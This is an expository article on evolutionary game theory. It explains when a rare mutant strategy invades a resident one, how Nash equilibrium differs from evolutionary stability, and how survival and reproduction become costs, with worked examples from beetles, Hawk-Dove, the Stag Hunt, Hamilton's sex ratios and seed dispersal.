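# When one strategy invades another: cost comparison in population games and evolutionary stability

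## What it means for one strategy to invade another

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in large populations whose members affect one another's survival and reproduction. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, dates the field from a series of papers by the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wanted to explain why fights between animals are so often ritualized. The central calculation compares an individual who behaves as nearly everybody in the population does with one who behaves differently. If behaving differently reduces an individual's chances of surviving and leaving offspring by less, that behaviour starts to spread, and biologists say that it invades.

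### Strategies, residents and costs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one participant's result depends on what the others do. A population game has very many participants, each too small to matter alone, and an individual's result depends on its own strategy and on the distribution of strategies around it. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) opens with commuters choosing a route to work. A driver's delay depends on the route and on how many other drivers use the same roads, but not on who those drivers are. The payoff is the negative of the delay.

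A pure strategy is a single fixed way of behaving, such as always escalating a fight. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, such as escalating with probability two thirds and otherwise not escalating. The same probabilities can also describe a population in which two thirds of the animals always escalate and one third never do. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, point out that an animal paired with a random opponent has the same chance of meeting each behaviour in both cases, so one letter, x, can stand for both a strategy and the composition of a population.

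The resident strategy is the one nearly everyone uses. A mutant strategy is a different one used by newcomers who make up a small share of the population. The term "mutant" comes from genetics, but the newcomers could also be migrants or people trying something new. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe a cultural interpretation of the theory in which individuals copy whoever is doing better, without any genetic change.

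Write D(y,x) for the expected loss of survival or reproduction to an individual that uses strategy y in a population that uses strategy x. The first letter is the individual and the second is its surroundings, so D(y,x) and D(x,y) are different quantities. Where individuals meet in random pairs, and c_ij is the cost to a user of pure strategy i of meeting a user of pure strategy j, the cost is an average over all the possible meetings:

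D(y,x) = Σ_i Σ_j y_i c_ij x_j

Here y_i is the probability that the individual plays i, and x_j is the probability that its opponent plays j. Road congestion can't be broken down into pairwise interactions like this, but D(y,x) can still be defined as the expected delay.

A mutant strategy y invades a resident strategy x if

D(x,x) > D(y,x).

In words, the residents' strategy costs them more than the mutant strategy costs its rare users. Both costs are measured in surroundings x, because mutants are so rare that both groups interact almost entirely with residents.

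Most of the literature uses payoffs instead of costs. Higher payoffs are better, so the inequality is reversed. Strategy y invades x if π(y,x) > π(x,x), where π(y,x) is the payoff to a y-user among x-users. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024), a study of cooperation between players who meet repeatedly, uses this condition, requiring mutants to earn more among residents than the residents do. We can convert payoffs to costs by subtracting every payoff from a fixed number, which cancels because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

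### A worked example with beetles

Easley and Kleinberg's first example concerns beetles that compete in pairs for food. Two beetles of the same size share the food equally, but a large beetle takes most of it from a small one. A large body uses more energy, so a large beetle benefits less from the same meal. A small beetle's payoff is 5 against another small beetle and 1 against a large one, while a large beetle's payoff is 8 against a small beetle and 3 against another large one. If we define cost as the shortfall from 8, the highest payoff, the corresponding costs are 3, 7, 0 and 5.

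| | Among small beetles | Among large beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a small beetle | 3 | 7 |
| Cost to a large beetle | 0 | 5 |

To see whether one strategy invades another, we compare losses within a single column of the table. In a population of small beetles, a small beetle loses 3 and a rare large one loses nothing, so Large invades Small. In a population of large beetles, a large beetle loses 5 and a rare small one loses 7, so Small does not invade Large.

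Whether large beetles can invade a population of small ones depends on how a rare large beetle does among small ones. It does not depend on comparing a population of only small beetles, which lose 3 each, with one of only large beetles, which lose 5 each, because no beetle chooses between the two populations. A rare large beetle does very well against the small ones around it. As its descendants multiply, they meet each other more often. When half the population is large, a small beetle loses 5 on average and a large one 2.5, so the large type is still spreading, even though the average loss across the population has risen from 3 to 3.75. The average loss keeps rising until every beetle is large and loses 5. Easley and Kleinberg explain that each beetle's environment includes all the other beetles, and that this environment becomes more hostile as the large ones spread.

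Easley and Kleinberg report laboratory evidence for this pattern from Turner and Chao, who studied two variants of a virus that infects bacteria. Φ6 makes products it needs to copy itself. ΦH2 copies itself less well alone but can exploit what Φ6 makes. Turner and Chao estimated payoffs from measured replication rates. On a scale where a Φ6 virus among its own kind gets 1.00, a ΦH2 virus among Φ6 gets 1.99, so ΦH2 can invade. In a population of ΦH2, a ΦH2 virus gets 0.83 and a Φ6 virus gets only 0.65, so Φ6 cannot invade, even though an all-Φ6 population does better than an all-ΦH2 one. The estimates are approximate because factors such as population density also affect the viruses.

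### Invasion in both directions, or in neither

Invasion does not sort strategies into better and worse, although the beetle example could suggest that it does. Two other standard games, again with Easley and Kleinberg's payoffs, are counterexamples.

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for food. A hawk behaves aggressively and a dove gives way. Two hawks that meet risk destroying the food and injuring each other. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag succeeds only if both hunters take part, while hunting hare brings a smaller but certain meal. Each cost in the table is again the shortfall from the best payoff in that game.

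| Resident x | Rare mutant y | D(x,x) | D(y,x) | Does y invade x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Large | Small | 5 | 7 | No |
| Dove | Hawk | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Hawk | Dove | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 1 | No |
| Hare | Stag | 1 | 4 | No |

Hawk invades Dove, because a lone hawk takes most of the food from every dove it meets. Dove also invades Hawk, because a lone dove stays out of the fights that hawks have with each other. In the Stag Hunt, neither strategy invades the other. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters catches nothing, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters eats less than everyone else.

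Traulsen and Hauert sort all games with two strategies into four cases: dominance, where only one strategy invades the other (as with the beetles); coexistence, where each invades the other; bistability, where neither invades the other; and neutrality, where the two always do equally well. With three strategies, invasion can also form a cycle. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper invades a population of Rock, Scissors invades Paper, and Rock invades Scissors.

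Wright and Vetsigian (2016), in *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria*, tested how often 18 strains of bacteria, nearly all from the soil genus *Streptomyces*, could invade one another. They introduced each strain into an established population of each other strain, typically at less than 0.1% of the resident's numbers, and followed the mixture through three growth cycles. A strain counted as an invader if it reached at least 1% of the total. In seven pairs, each strain invaded the other and both were still present at the end. In 63 pairs, neither strain invaded. The researchers concluded that the strains could not be fully ranked by competitive ability. Their best-fitting hierarchy had six strains tied at the top, none of which could invade any of the others. They found no rock-paper-scissors cycles.

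The 1% threshold could have missed some slow invaders, which would make the figure of 63 a little too high. But successful invaders had usually displaced the resident almost completely within one or two cycles, so slow ones were probably rare. The experiment is good evidence about the pattern of invasions because it measured growth directly, but it did not estimate costs, so it cannot test any particular cost function.

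### Growing when rare

A strategy invades another if it increases when rare, but it does not necessarily take over the population. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, if a share h of the population are hawks, a dove loses 2 + 2h on average and a hawk loses 5h. The first hawks lose almost nothing while doves lose about 2, so hawks multiply. Their advantage shrinks as they become common and disappears at h = 2/3, where both types lose 10/3. Doves that enter a population of hawks also increase, until they make up a third of it.

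Biologists who model reproduction explicitly often replace the gap in cost with invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant relative to the resident. Like the gap in cost, invasion fitness describes only the start of an invasion. *Evolution of unconditional dispersal in periodic environments* (2010), a mathematical study of how readily organisms should move between habitats, calculates the factor by which a rare mutant population multiplies. If the factor is above one, the mutants increase while they are rare, but the eventual fate of both mutants and residents depends on the details of the full model. (*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (2026) uses the expected logarithm of relative growth, so its threshold is zero instead of one.) *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (2024) limits its invasion analysis to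 the onset, on the grounds that it is much harder to determine whether the invader replaces the resident or coexists with it.

*Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, however, assumes that a mutant that passes the payoff test goes on to become the majority, and at each step of its model the mutant with the largest advantage replaces the residents entirely. This simplification is reasonable for following a long series of replacements when the invasion function is well behaved, but it would give the wrong answer for doves among hawks. Chance also matters in a finite population, so *More can be better* (2022) treats whether one mutant's descendants take over the whole population as a separate question from whether selection favours the invasion.

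### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A resident strategy that no mutant invades is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, x is a Nash equilibrium if

D(y,x) ≥ D(x,x) for every strategy y.

If x is a Nash equilibrium, an individual surrounded by x-users cannot lower its cost by using another strategy. Large is a Nash equilibrium in the beetle game, and so are Stag and Hare in the Stag Hunt. Neither Hawk nor Dove is one, but the mixture of one third Dove and two thirds Hawk is. Against that mixture, an animal loses 10/3 whether it uses Hawk, Dove or any blend of the two.

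The definition uses "greater than or equal to", and the case of equality matters. In Easley and Kleinberg's variant of the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets an extra benefit when nobody else is hunting hares. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters now loses 0, the same as the stag hunters, so D(y,x) = D(x,x). Hare does not invade Stag by the definition above, and Stag is still a Nash equilibrium. But a population of stag hunters is not safe, because a hare hunter does better than a stag hunter when matched with another hare hunter.

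Seeing this requires putting the mutants into the population. If a share ε of the population uses y and the rest uses x, the population as a whole plays the mixture

x_ε = (1−ε)x + εy.

A strategy x is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy y

D(x,x_ε) < D(y,x_ε) whenever ε is above zero and small enough.

To resist invasion, the residents must lose strictly less than any mutants do once those mutants have arrived in small numbers. Sandholm's 2007 survey and *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) give this condition in payoffs, so the inequality is reversed. How small the mutants' share must be may depend on the mutant, and finding the largest share that a population can withstand takes a further calculation.

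In the altered Stag Hunt, a stag hunter loses 4ε in the mixed population and a hare hunter loses ε. Hare hunters do better at any share above zero, so Stag is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. The Hawk-Dove mixture, however, resists invasion. Suppose pure hawks make up a tenth of the population and the rest use the mixture, so that Dove accounts for 30% of all play. A pure hawk loses 3.5, while a resident loses 3.4 when it plays Dove and 3.5 when it plays Hawk, or about 3.47 on average. If the newcomers are pure doves, they lose 3.2 and the residents lose about 3.07. These are two cases at a single share, whereas a two-part test covers every mutant at once.

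The literature uses "invade" in different senses. Avramopoulos quotes Maynard Smith's description of an ESS as a strategy such that, once everyone has adopted it, "no mutant strategy could invade the population under the influence of natural selection". This sense must include mutants like the hare hunters, which start from a tie and then gain, so it is wider than the strict inequality D(x,x) > D(y,x). Easley and Kleinberg use the word even more loosely. When they write that one strategy invades another "at level x", they mean only that a share x of the population uses the invading strategy, whether or not it does well.

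## Why the invaders are pictured as a small share of a continuum

The condition for invasion compares costs at the start of a mutant's arrival, when the population is still all residents, while the condition for an ESS compares them later, once mutants make up a share ε of the population.

### From a lone mutant to a small share

In the biological story, a mutation in one gene changes how one animal behaves. Its offspring inherit the gene and behave as their parent did, which biologists call breeding true. If the line survives long enough, its members make up some share ε of the population, perhaps one in a thousand. By then carriers sometimes meet other carriers, which the first one could not do.

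To simplify, the theory assumes a population so large that it forms a continuum. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, represent the players by the points between 0 and 1 and measure a group by the length it occupies, so a thousandth of the population has length 0.001. A single player is a point with no length, so one player's choice doesn't change the distribution of strategies. Such games are called "nonatomic" because no individual player has any mass.

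A lone mutant therefore loses D(y,x), while the residents around it still lose D(x,x). A positive share of mutants changes the population to x_ε, so residents and mutants both face that mixture. The table gives the costs for small beetles facing large ones, and for stag hunters facing hare hunters in the altered Stag Hunt.

| Share of mutants | Small beetle (resident) | Large beetle (mutant) | Stag hunter (resident) | Hare hunter (mutant) |
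|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone mutant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 3.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

As ε shrinks, x_ε approaches x. If costs are continuous, so that a slight change in the population changes them only slightly, D(x,x_ε) approaches D(x,x) and D(y,x_ε) approaches D(y,x). The costs to a lone mutant and its neighbours are the limit of the costs with a small share of mutants. If these limiting costs differ, as they do for the beetles, the same side has the lower cost for every small enough ε, and the simpler calculation is enough. If they are equal, as in the altered Stag Hunt, the limit doesn't determine which side does better at a positive share.

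Where individuals meet in random pairs, the gap in cost splits exactly into two parts:

D(y,x_ε) − D(x,x_ε) = (1−ε)[D(y,x) − D(x,x)] + ε[D(y,y) − D(x,y)].

Meetings with residents have weight 1−ε, and meetings with mutants have weight ε. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, make the same split between common and rare contests. The rare contests decide the outcome only when the two strategies do equally well in the common ones.

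If payoffs are not continuous, comparing costs when the invaders' share is zero can give the wrong answer for small positive shares. Suppose an empty back road saves a lone driver ten minutes, but jams and becomes slower than the other routes as soon as any positive share of drivers uses it, however small. Hadikhanloo and colleagues rule this out by requiring continuous payoffs in their definition of the game.

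The continuum model also cannot show how a lone mutant grows into a positive share of the population. Any finite number of points has length zero, so the mutant's share would stay at zero however many offspring it left. The theory therefore has to assume that mutants already make up a share ε. In a real population, a promising mutant may die out by chance before reaching that share, a possibility covered by the theory of finite populations.

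### How biologists reached the definition

Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, studied insects whose females lay their eggs in a shared host, such as the larva of another insect. The offspring mate among themselves, and then the daughters leave to find new hosts. A female who produces many sons makes them compete with one another for few mates. Hamilton measured her success by her daughters plus the matings her sons obtain. If two females share a host, and x and x₀ are the fractions of sons they produce, the first female's success is proportional to

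1 − 2x + 2x/(x + x₀).

Taking cost as the shortfall from 1.5, we can compare females that produce one quarter sons with females that produce one half.

| | Partner produces 1/4 sons | Partner produces 1/2 sons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing 1/4 sons | 0 | 1/3 |
| Cost of producing 1/2 sons | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A female that produces one quarter sons has a cost 1/6 lower, whichever partner she has. If females pair at random, the advantage is therefore 1/6 whether the type is rare or common. Hamilton called such a sex ratio "unbeatable", meaning that it has a selective advantage over any other at every gene frequency. This is a stronger requirement than evolutionary stability, because an ESS has to do better only while the mutants are few.

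The table also shows why we should not just compare the losses of the two females in a single meeting. When unlike females share a host, the one who produces half sons loses 1/6 and her partner loses 1/3. Her type still declines, because its average loss across all hosts is higher than the other type's. Hamilton noted that producing half sons would be the right choice for a player who aimed only to outscore her partner, but that natural selection does not favor outscoring a partner.

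Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the term "evolutionarily stable strategy", crediting Hamilton's work as one source. They defined it roughly as a strategy such that, if most of a population adopts it, no "mutant" strategy would give higher reproductive fitness. They tested the idea on five styles of fighting, simulating 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. Hawk always fights dangerously, and Mouse retreats at once from a dangerous attack. To decide whether Hawk was stable, they looked only at results against Hawks, because in a population almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk. If we count cost as the shortfall from 80, the highest average payoff in their simulations, the average cost against Hawks is 99.5 for a Hawk and 60.5 for a Mouse, so Mouse invades.

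That is the lone-mutant calculation. Their formal definition added that if the mutant and the resident strategy do equally well against the resident, the resident must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. They explained that a tied mutant would increase by genetic drift, the random variation in how many offspring individuals leave, until mutants often met each other. Such drift happens only in a finite population.

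Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, reached the same condition without drift. He calculated each strategy's expected fitness in a population where a fraction p used one and 1−p used the other. Mutants meet one another from the start, at a rate set by their share, and these meetings break the tie when both strategies do equally well against the resident.

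Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wrote the mixture in its modern form, (1−ε)p + εq, where p is the resident state, q is the mutant state, and ε is the proportion of players in the mutant group. Their definition is more general than Maynard Smith's 1974 version, which averaged over pairwise contests. It lets fitness depend on the whole population state, so it also covers cases like road congestion. They then let ε approach zero to show that no lone mutant can do strictly better than the residents at an ESS, which means that every ESS is a Nash equilibrium.

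The verbal definitions remained less strict than the formulas. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) required only that no mutant can do better than an ESS once the whole population uses it. Read literally, this describes a Nash equilibrium, so it would count the stag hunters in the altered Stag Hunt as stable.

### The parallel idea in economics

Economists had a similar picture available earlier in John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis, though few could have read it. In the thesis's "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, each role in a game is filled repeatedly from a large population, whose members learn from experience which actions do well. The equilibrium probabilities describe how often each action occurs, and no player has to reason about the game as a whole. The passage is on page 21 of the thesis and, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game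 Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), does not appear in any other publication by Nash.

In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973), Schmeidler extended Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists to games with a continuum of players. He also showed that, under a restriction on payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which every player uses a pure strategy. Maynard Smith and Price published their definition the same year. Schmeidler's examples, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Non-atomic game*, include elections and drivers choosing among roads. In each, one person has no influence but large groups do.

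In Schmeidler's equilibrium for a continuum of players, no single player can gain by switching, so the condition covers only deviators of zero mass. Biologists needed to know what happens after the deviators have multiplied, so they gave them a small positive share of the population.

### What each assumption does

When invaders are rare, everyone's surroundings stay close to x. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that a rare mutant has a negligible effect on the environment the residents create, but that environment has a large effect on the mutant. A strategy that fails when rare may still succeed when common. In the original Stag Hunt, a few stag hunters among hare hunters do badly, but they would do better than the hare hunters if they arrived as more than three quarters of the population.

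*Inheritance without recombination* turns a lower cost into a larger share. Taylor and Jonker assumed haploid individuals, which carry one copy of each chromosome, and offspring that use their parent's strategy. In sexual species, recombination shuffles the parents' genes, so a strategy that depends on several of them may not be passed on intact. Even a single gene can behave differently when individuals carry two copies of it. Hamilton's formula gives 0.25 as the unbeatable fraction of sons for two females per host. His genetic simulation of insects whose females have two copies of each gene and whose males have one gave a fraction between 0.205 and 0.215, a discrepancy he could not explain. The simple model correctly predicted that females should produce far fewer sons than daughters, but its fraction of sons was somewhat too high.

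*Random mixing* lets us use the same x_ε for residents and mutants. Suppose instead that females with half sons always shared a host with a female of the other type. When the two types are equally common, every host then has one of each, so females with half sons lose 1/6 and the others lose 1/3. The type with half sons therefore spreads, although it would lose under random mixing. Hamilton found that it still could not spread when very rare. In populations where neighbours tend to be relatives, mutants meet one another more often than they would under random mixing, and the comparison can change even while mutants are rare.

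*A settled resident population* gives x and D(x,x) definite values. If the doves in a Hawk-Dove population are still giving way to hawks, a newcomer that does well today may do badly a few generations later. In models that follow population size, settling also fixes the standard for comparison. Geritz shows that residents whose numbers neither vanish nor grow without limit must have a long-run average growth rate of zero, so a mutant invades if its own rate is above zero. A mutant with a rate of exactly zero is the counterpart of a tie, and the calculation cannot decide its fate. (Environments that never settle need a different average.)

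*One mutation at a time* means that x_ε contains only one kind of newcomer. This restriction matters in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation. Retaliator fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous attack, while Prober-Retaliator also sometimes starts a dangerous fight to test its opponent. Among Retaliators, a Prober-Retaliator loses 53.1 and a Retaliator 51, so Prober-Retaliator does not invade. But Mouse and Retaliator never start a dangerous fight, so they do equally well when only the two of them are present, and Mice can accumulate by drift. Probing is an advantage against Mice, and once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but because it ties with Mouse, it fails the formal condition they gave later in the same paper.

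### When randomisers and pure types are equivalent

The letter x can stand either for identical animals that each choose at random or for a mixture of lifelong hawks and doves, and Maynard Smith accepted both readings of a mixed ESS. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, a study of games with very many players, likewise writes the shares of players choosing each action as a mixed strategy, but notes that no player in the model randomizes.

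For an individual entering the population, the two cases are equivalent if it meets opponents at random and cannot tell in advance what they will do, and if the animals that randomise do so independently. The population must also be large. Among 900 animals that each play Hawk with probability two thirds, the actual share of Hawk play typically differs from two thirds by about 1.6 percentage points. Among a million, it differs by about 0.05 percentage points, and in a continuum the difference disappears.

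The equivalence fails if animals can recognize one another. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that if some animals fight recklessly against everyone, others would benefit from learning to identify and avoid them. They can do this if the reckless animals are lifelong hawks, but not if animals choose afresh in each fight, because an opponent's record then contains no useful information.

The two cases can also diverge after the mutants have arrived, even when their average costs agree. Taylor and Jonker give a game with three pure strategies in which the residents use them in the proportions 15:11:9 and the mutants in the proportions 18:17:0. If we convert payoffs to costs by subtracting each from 5, the highest payoff, both groups lose 2.543 on average among residents alone. When mutants make up 10% of the population, the residents lose 2.564 on average and the mutants 2.562. If every mutant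 randomises between strategies 1 and 2 in the proportions 18:17, each has the same small advantage and passes on the same strategy. If each mutant instead uses a single pure strategy, those using strategy 1 lose 2.637 and those using strategy 2 lose only 2.483. Strategy 2 then gains on strategy 1 in the next generation, and the group moves away from the proportions that gave it its advantage. Taylor and Jonker observed that the group could keep those proportions only if users of strategy 2 somehow passed part of their reproductive success to users of strategy 1.

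## Turning survival and reproduction into a cost

In the games so far, a cost was a shortfall from the best payoff. Such costs show which strategy does better, but not how many more offspring it leaves. To predict how fast a mutant spreads, we have to define D from survival and births.

### Cost as the negative logarithm of survival

Consider animals that breed once, all at the same age, and then die. Strategies differ in the chance of surviving to breed, but every survivor leaves the same number of offspring, B. Define D as the negative natural logarithm of the chance of survival, so that

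survival = exp(−D).

An animal that is certain to survive has a cost of 0, and one with a survival chance of one half has a cost of 0.69. Because the cost is logarithmic, the costs of successive dangers add. An animal that survives the winter with probability 0.8 and the spring with probability 0.6 survives both with probability 0.48, and its costs of 0.22 and 0.51 add to 0.73.

Suppose a generation begins with M mutants using y and N residents using x, so that the mutants' share is ε = M/(M+N). The next generation contains M·B·exp(−D(y,x_ε)) mutants and N·B·exp(−D(x,x_ε)) residents. Dividing one by the other cancels B:

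M′/N′ = (M/N) · exp(D(x,x_ε) − D(y,x_ε)).

The ratio of mutants to residents therefore rises whenever the residents' cost is higher than the mutants', and the difference determines how fast. A difference of 0.1 raises the ratio by about 10.5% per generation. A food shortage that kills half the young of each strategy cancels out of the ratio, as B does.

The same identity follows from the usual rule in population genetics, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, write as a type's present share times its fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness. Both types have the same divisor, so it drops out of their ratio. (For small gaps and short generations, the rule approaches the replicator equation, the standard equation for how shares change over time.)

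The table shows two invasions that start from a 1% share. In one, the mutants' cost is always 0.2 below the residents'. In the other, hawks enter a population of doves. Both types' costs are a tenth of those used earlier, so when hawks make up a share h of the population, a dove's cost is 0.2 + 0.2h and a hawk's is 0.5h.

| Generation | Mutants with a constant advantage of 0.2 | Hawks among doves |
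|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 35.5% | 25.2% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 46.2% |
| 40 | 96.8% | 57.3% |

The two invasions look much alike for the first ten generations, because the hawks' advantage starts at 0.197 and shrinks slowly while they are rare. After that, their spread slows as they approach two thirds of the population, where their advantage disappears.

### Averaging within a generation

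The hawk column assumes that each animal has many small encounters, so all animals of one type face nearly the same total risk. If risks differ between animals using the same strategy, we have to average their survival before taking the logarithm.

An individual's hazard is its accumulated risk, and it survives with probability exp(−hazard). Suppose users of strategy A face a hazard of 0 or 2 with equal chance, while users of strategy B always face 0.8. Half of A's users survive for certain and the other half survive with probability 0.135, so A's mean survival probability is 0.57, compared with 0.45 for B. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by 26% per generation. Comparing mean hazards would wrongly predict that the ratio shrinks, because A's mean hazard is 1 and B's is 0.8.

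The averages disagree because extra hazard does less and less additional damage. A hazard of 2 already kills 86% of those exposed to it, and doubling it kills only another 12%. The correct cost is

D = −ln(mean survival),

which is 0.566 for A and 0.8 for B. It is never higher than the mean hazard, and when hazards are small it is lower by about half their variance.

This matters for any cost built from pairwise meetings. Suppose each animal in the Hawk-Dove population has only one encounter per generation, with the same scaled costs. A hawk then faces a hazard of 0 or 0.5, while a dove faces 0.2 or 0.4. Averaging survival rather than hazard favours the hawks because their hazards vary more, so the two types do equally well when hawks make up 74% of the population instead of 67%.

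The rule assumes that individuals survive or die independently of one another, so that in a large population the proportion surviving matches the mean. If a hard winter hits every user of a strategy at once, the relevant average is taken across generations and follows a different rule.

### When survival is not enough

*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) starts with the simple case in which fitness is just the survival rate. Survival alone is enough to measure fitness when survivors leave equal numbers of offspring at the same age.

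If the numbers differ but the timing does not, births enter the logarithm:

D = −ln(survival × offspring per survivor).

Suppose residents survive with probability 0.5 and then leave four offspring, while mutants survive with probability 0.4 and then leave six. If we count only survival, the mutants have the higher cost, 0.92 against 0.69. But a newborn mutant leaves 2.4 offspring on average and a newborn resident leaves 2, so including births changes the cost to −0.88 for mutants and −0.69 for residents, and the mutants invade. Costs can be negative because only the difference between them matters. Biologists often call −D "fitness". *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* explains that they use that word both for the number of descendants per individual and for its logarithm, because populations grow by multiplication.

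When generations overlap, the timing of offspring matters as well as their number. Smith and colleagues give the example of an organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. It lives for 10 units on average and leaves 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring in its lifetime. Its population grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If we double both rates, lifetime offspring stay at 2 but the growth rate doubles to 0.2. In a population recovering from a disaster, the faster-living type increases its share of the population because its offspring are born sooner and start breeding sooner.

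The two measures can also rank strategies in opposite orders.

| | Slow type | Fast type |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Death rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lifetime offspring | 2 | 1.5 |
| Growth rate | 0.1 | 0.15 |

These rates assume no crowding, and no population can keep growing at them. Smith and colleagues note that which measure better predicts invasion depends on the stage of life at which density limits the population. For example, suppose crowding adds the same extra death rate to everyone. A resident population of slow types stops growing when that extra rate reaches 0.1. A rare fast type then grows at 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 and invades, as its higher growth rate predicts. Now suppose crowding reduces all births by the same proportion. The slow residents stop growing when births are halved. A rare fast type then has a birth rate of 0.225 and a death rate of 0.3, so it dies out,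 as its lower number of lifetime offspring predicts.

Geritz works through a case of the second kind, in which strains of a virus compete for hosts. A new infection is a birth for the virus, and an infection ends when the host recovers or dies. The supply of uninfected hosts limits new infections, scaling them by the same factor for every strain. A mutant strain therefore invades if, for a given supply of hosts, each infected host passes it on to more new hosts over the whole infection than a host with the resident strain would. A strain that keeps its host alive longer can still lose if it spreads too slowly.

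The conflict between the measures disappears if we calculate both in the environment that the residents have created. Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, point out that the logarithm of a rare mutant's expected lifetime offspring has the same sign as its growth rate. In many models, dividing this logarithm by the mean age at reproduction gives a close approximation of the growth rate. In the example with extra deaths, a rare fast type leaves 0.45/0.4 = 1.125 offspring. The logarithm of that is 0.118, and dividing it by the mean age at reproduction, 2.5, gives 0.047, close to the true rate of 0.05. For overlapping generations, the safest choice of D is therefore the negative of a type's growth rate among the residents at their actual density. The identity for the ratio of mutants to residents then holds per unit of time instead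 of per generation.

### A model of dispersing seeds

All these calculations assume that an individual's prospects are a fair guide to the prospects of its strategy. Hamilton and May (1977), in *Dispersal in stable habitats*, studied a case where this assumption fails. They asked why organisms send so many offspring away even when the habitat is uniform and unchanging and most of the offspring that leave will die.

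In their simplest model, an asexual plant lives in a habitat with a fixed number of sites, each with room for one adult. Every adult produces the same large number of seeds and then dies. A fraction d of the seeds disperse. A fraction c of the dispersing seeds die on the way, and the survivors land on sites at random. All the seeds at a site, native or immigrant, then have an equal chance of becoming its next adult.

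If the whole population uses the same d, every site is equally crowded, and a seed that reaches any site wins it with the same probability p. An individual seed therefore succeeds with probability p if it stays at home and (1−c)p if it leaves. Leaving costs −ln(1−c) more than staying, or 0.69 more if half the dispersers die, so judged by the individual seed's cost, no seed should ever leave.

But a population in which no seed leaves is easy to invade. *Sex-biased dispersal* (Li and Kokko, 2018) describes a mutant parent that keeps one seed at home and sends out the rest. No other parent's seeds arrive, so the seed at home is certain to inherit the site. The seeds sent elsewhere may win more sites. The mutant therefore leaves more than one successor on average, while a resident parent leaves exactly one.

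To find the stable fraction, we need to count a parent's successors in general. Let residents disperse a fraction d and a rare mutant a fraction d′, and let one parent's seeds count as 1. At a resident's site, 1−d native seeds compete with (1−c)d immigrants, a total of 1−cd. At the mutant's site, 1−d′ native seeds compete with the same number of immigrants. Adding the chance that one of the mutant's seeds keeps the home site to the average number of sites its dispersers win gives

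λ(d′,d) = (1−d′)/(1−d′+(1−c)d) + (1−c)d′/(1−cd).

Kisdi (2016), in *Dispersal polymorphism in stable habitats*, uses the same two terms in a more general model. If d′ = d, the terms add up to 1, as they should in a population of constant size.

Suppose the mutant disperses slightly more than the residents do. For each extra unit of seed sent away, it gains (1−c)/(1−cd) sites elsewhere and loses (1−c)d/(1−cd)² of its chance at home. Gain and loss are equal when 1−cd = d, which gives

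d* = 1/(1+c).

Every other choice of d′ does worse against residents that disperse this fraction, because the home term curves downward as d′ increases and the other term is a straight line. If c = 0.5, the stable fraction is two thirds, and a mutant that either keeps all its seeds at home or sends them all away leaves only 0.75 successors on average.

The stable fraction is 91% when a tenth of dispersers die and 53% when nine tenths die. It never falls below one half, because the factor 1−c appears in both the gain and the loss. When dispersal is very dangerous, a seed sent away has little chance of winning a site, but few seeds from elsewhere arrive to compete for the home site, so leaving fewer seeds there only slightly reduces the parent's chance of keeping it.

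Hamilton and May noted that the stable strategy is not the best one for the population as a whole. At c = 0.5, a third of all seeds die in transit. A population that kept its seeds at home would fill the same sites without that loss, but the first mutant to disperse would invade it.

### Counting the lineage

The comparison between single seeds fails because it ignores who benefits when a seed leaves. Taylor (1988), in *An Inclusive Fitness Model for Dispersal of Offspring*, keeps track of this. A seed that leaves reduces its own chance of success by cp. The seeds still competing at home gain p between them, and the share of this gain that goes to natives of the site is

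k = (1−d)/(1−cd).

In the asexual model, those natives are siblings with the same strategy, so leaving helps the strategy spread whenever k is greater than c, even though it harms the seed that leaves. At d = 1/(1+c), k equals c, so there is no further gain.

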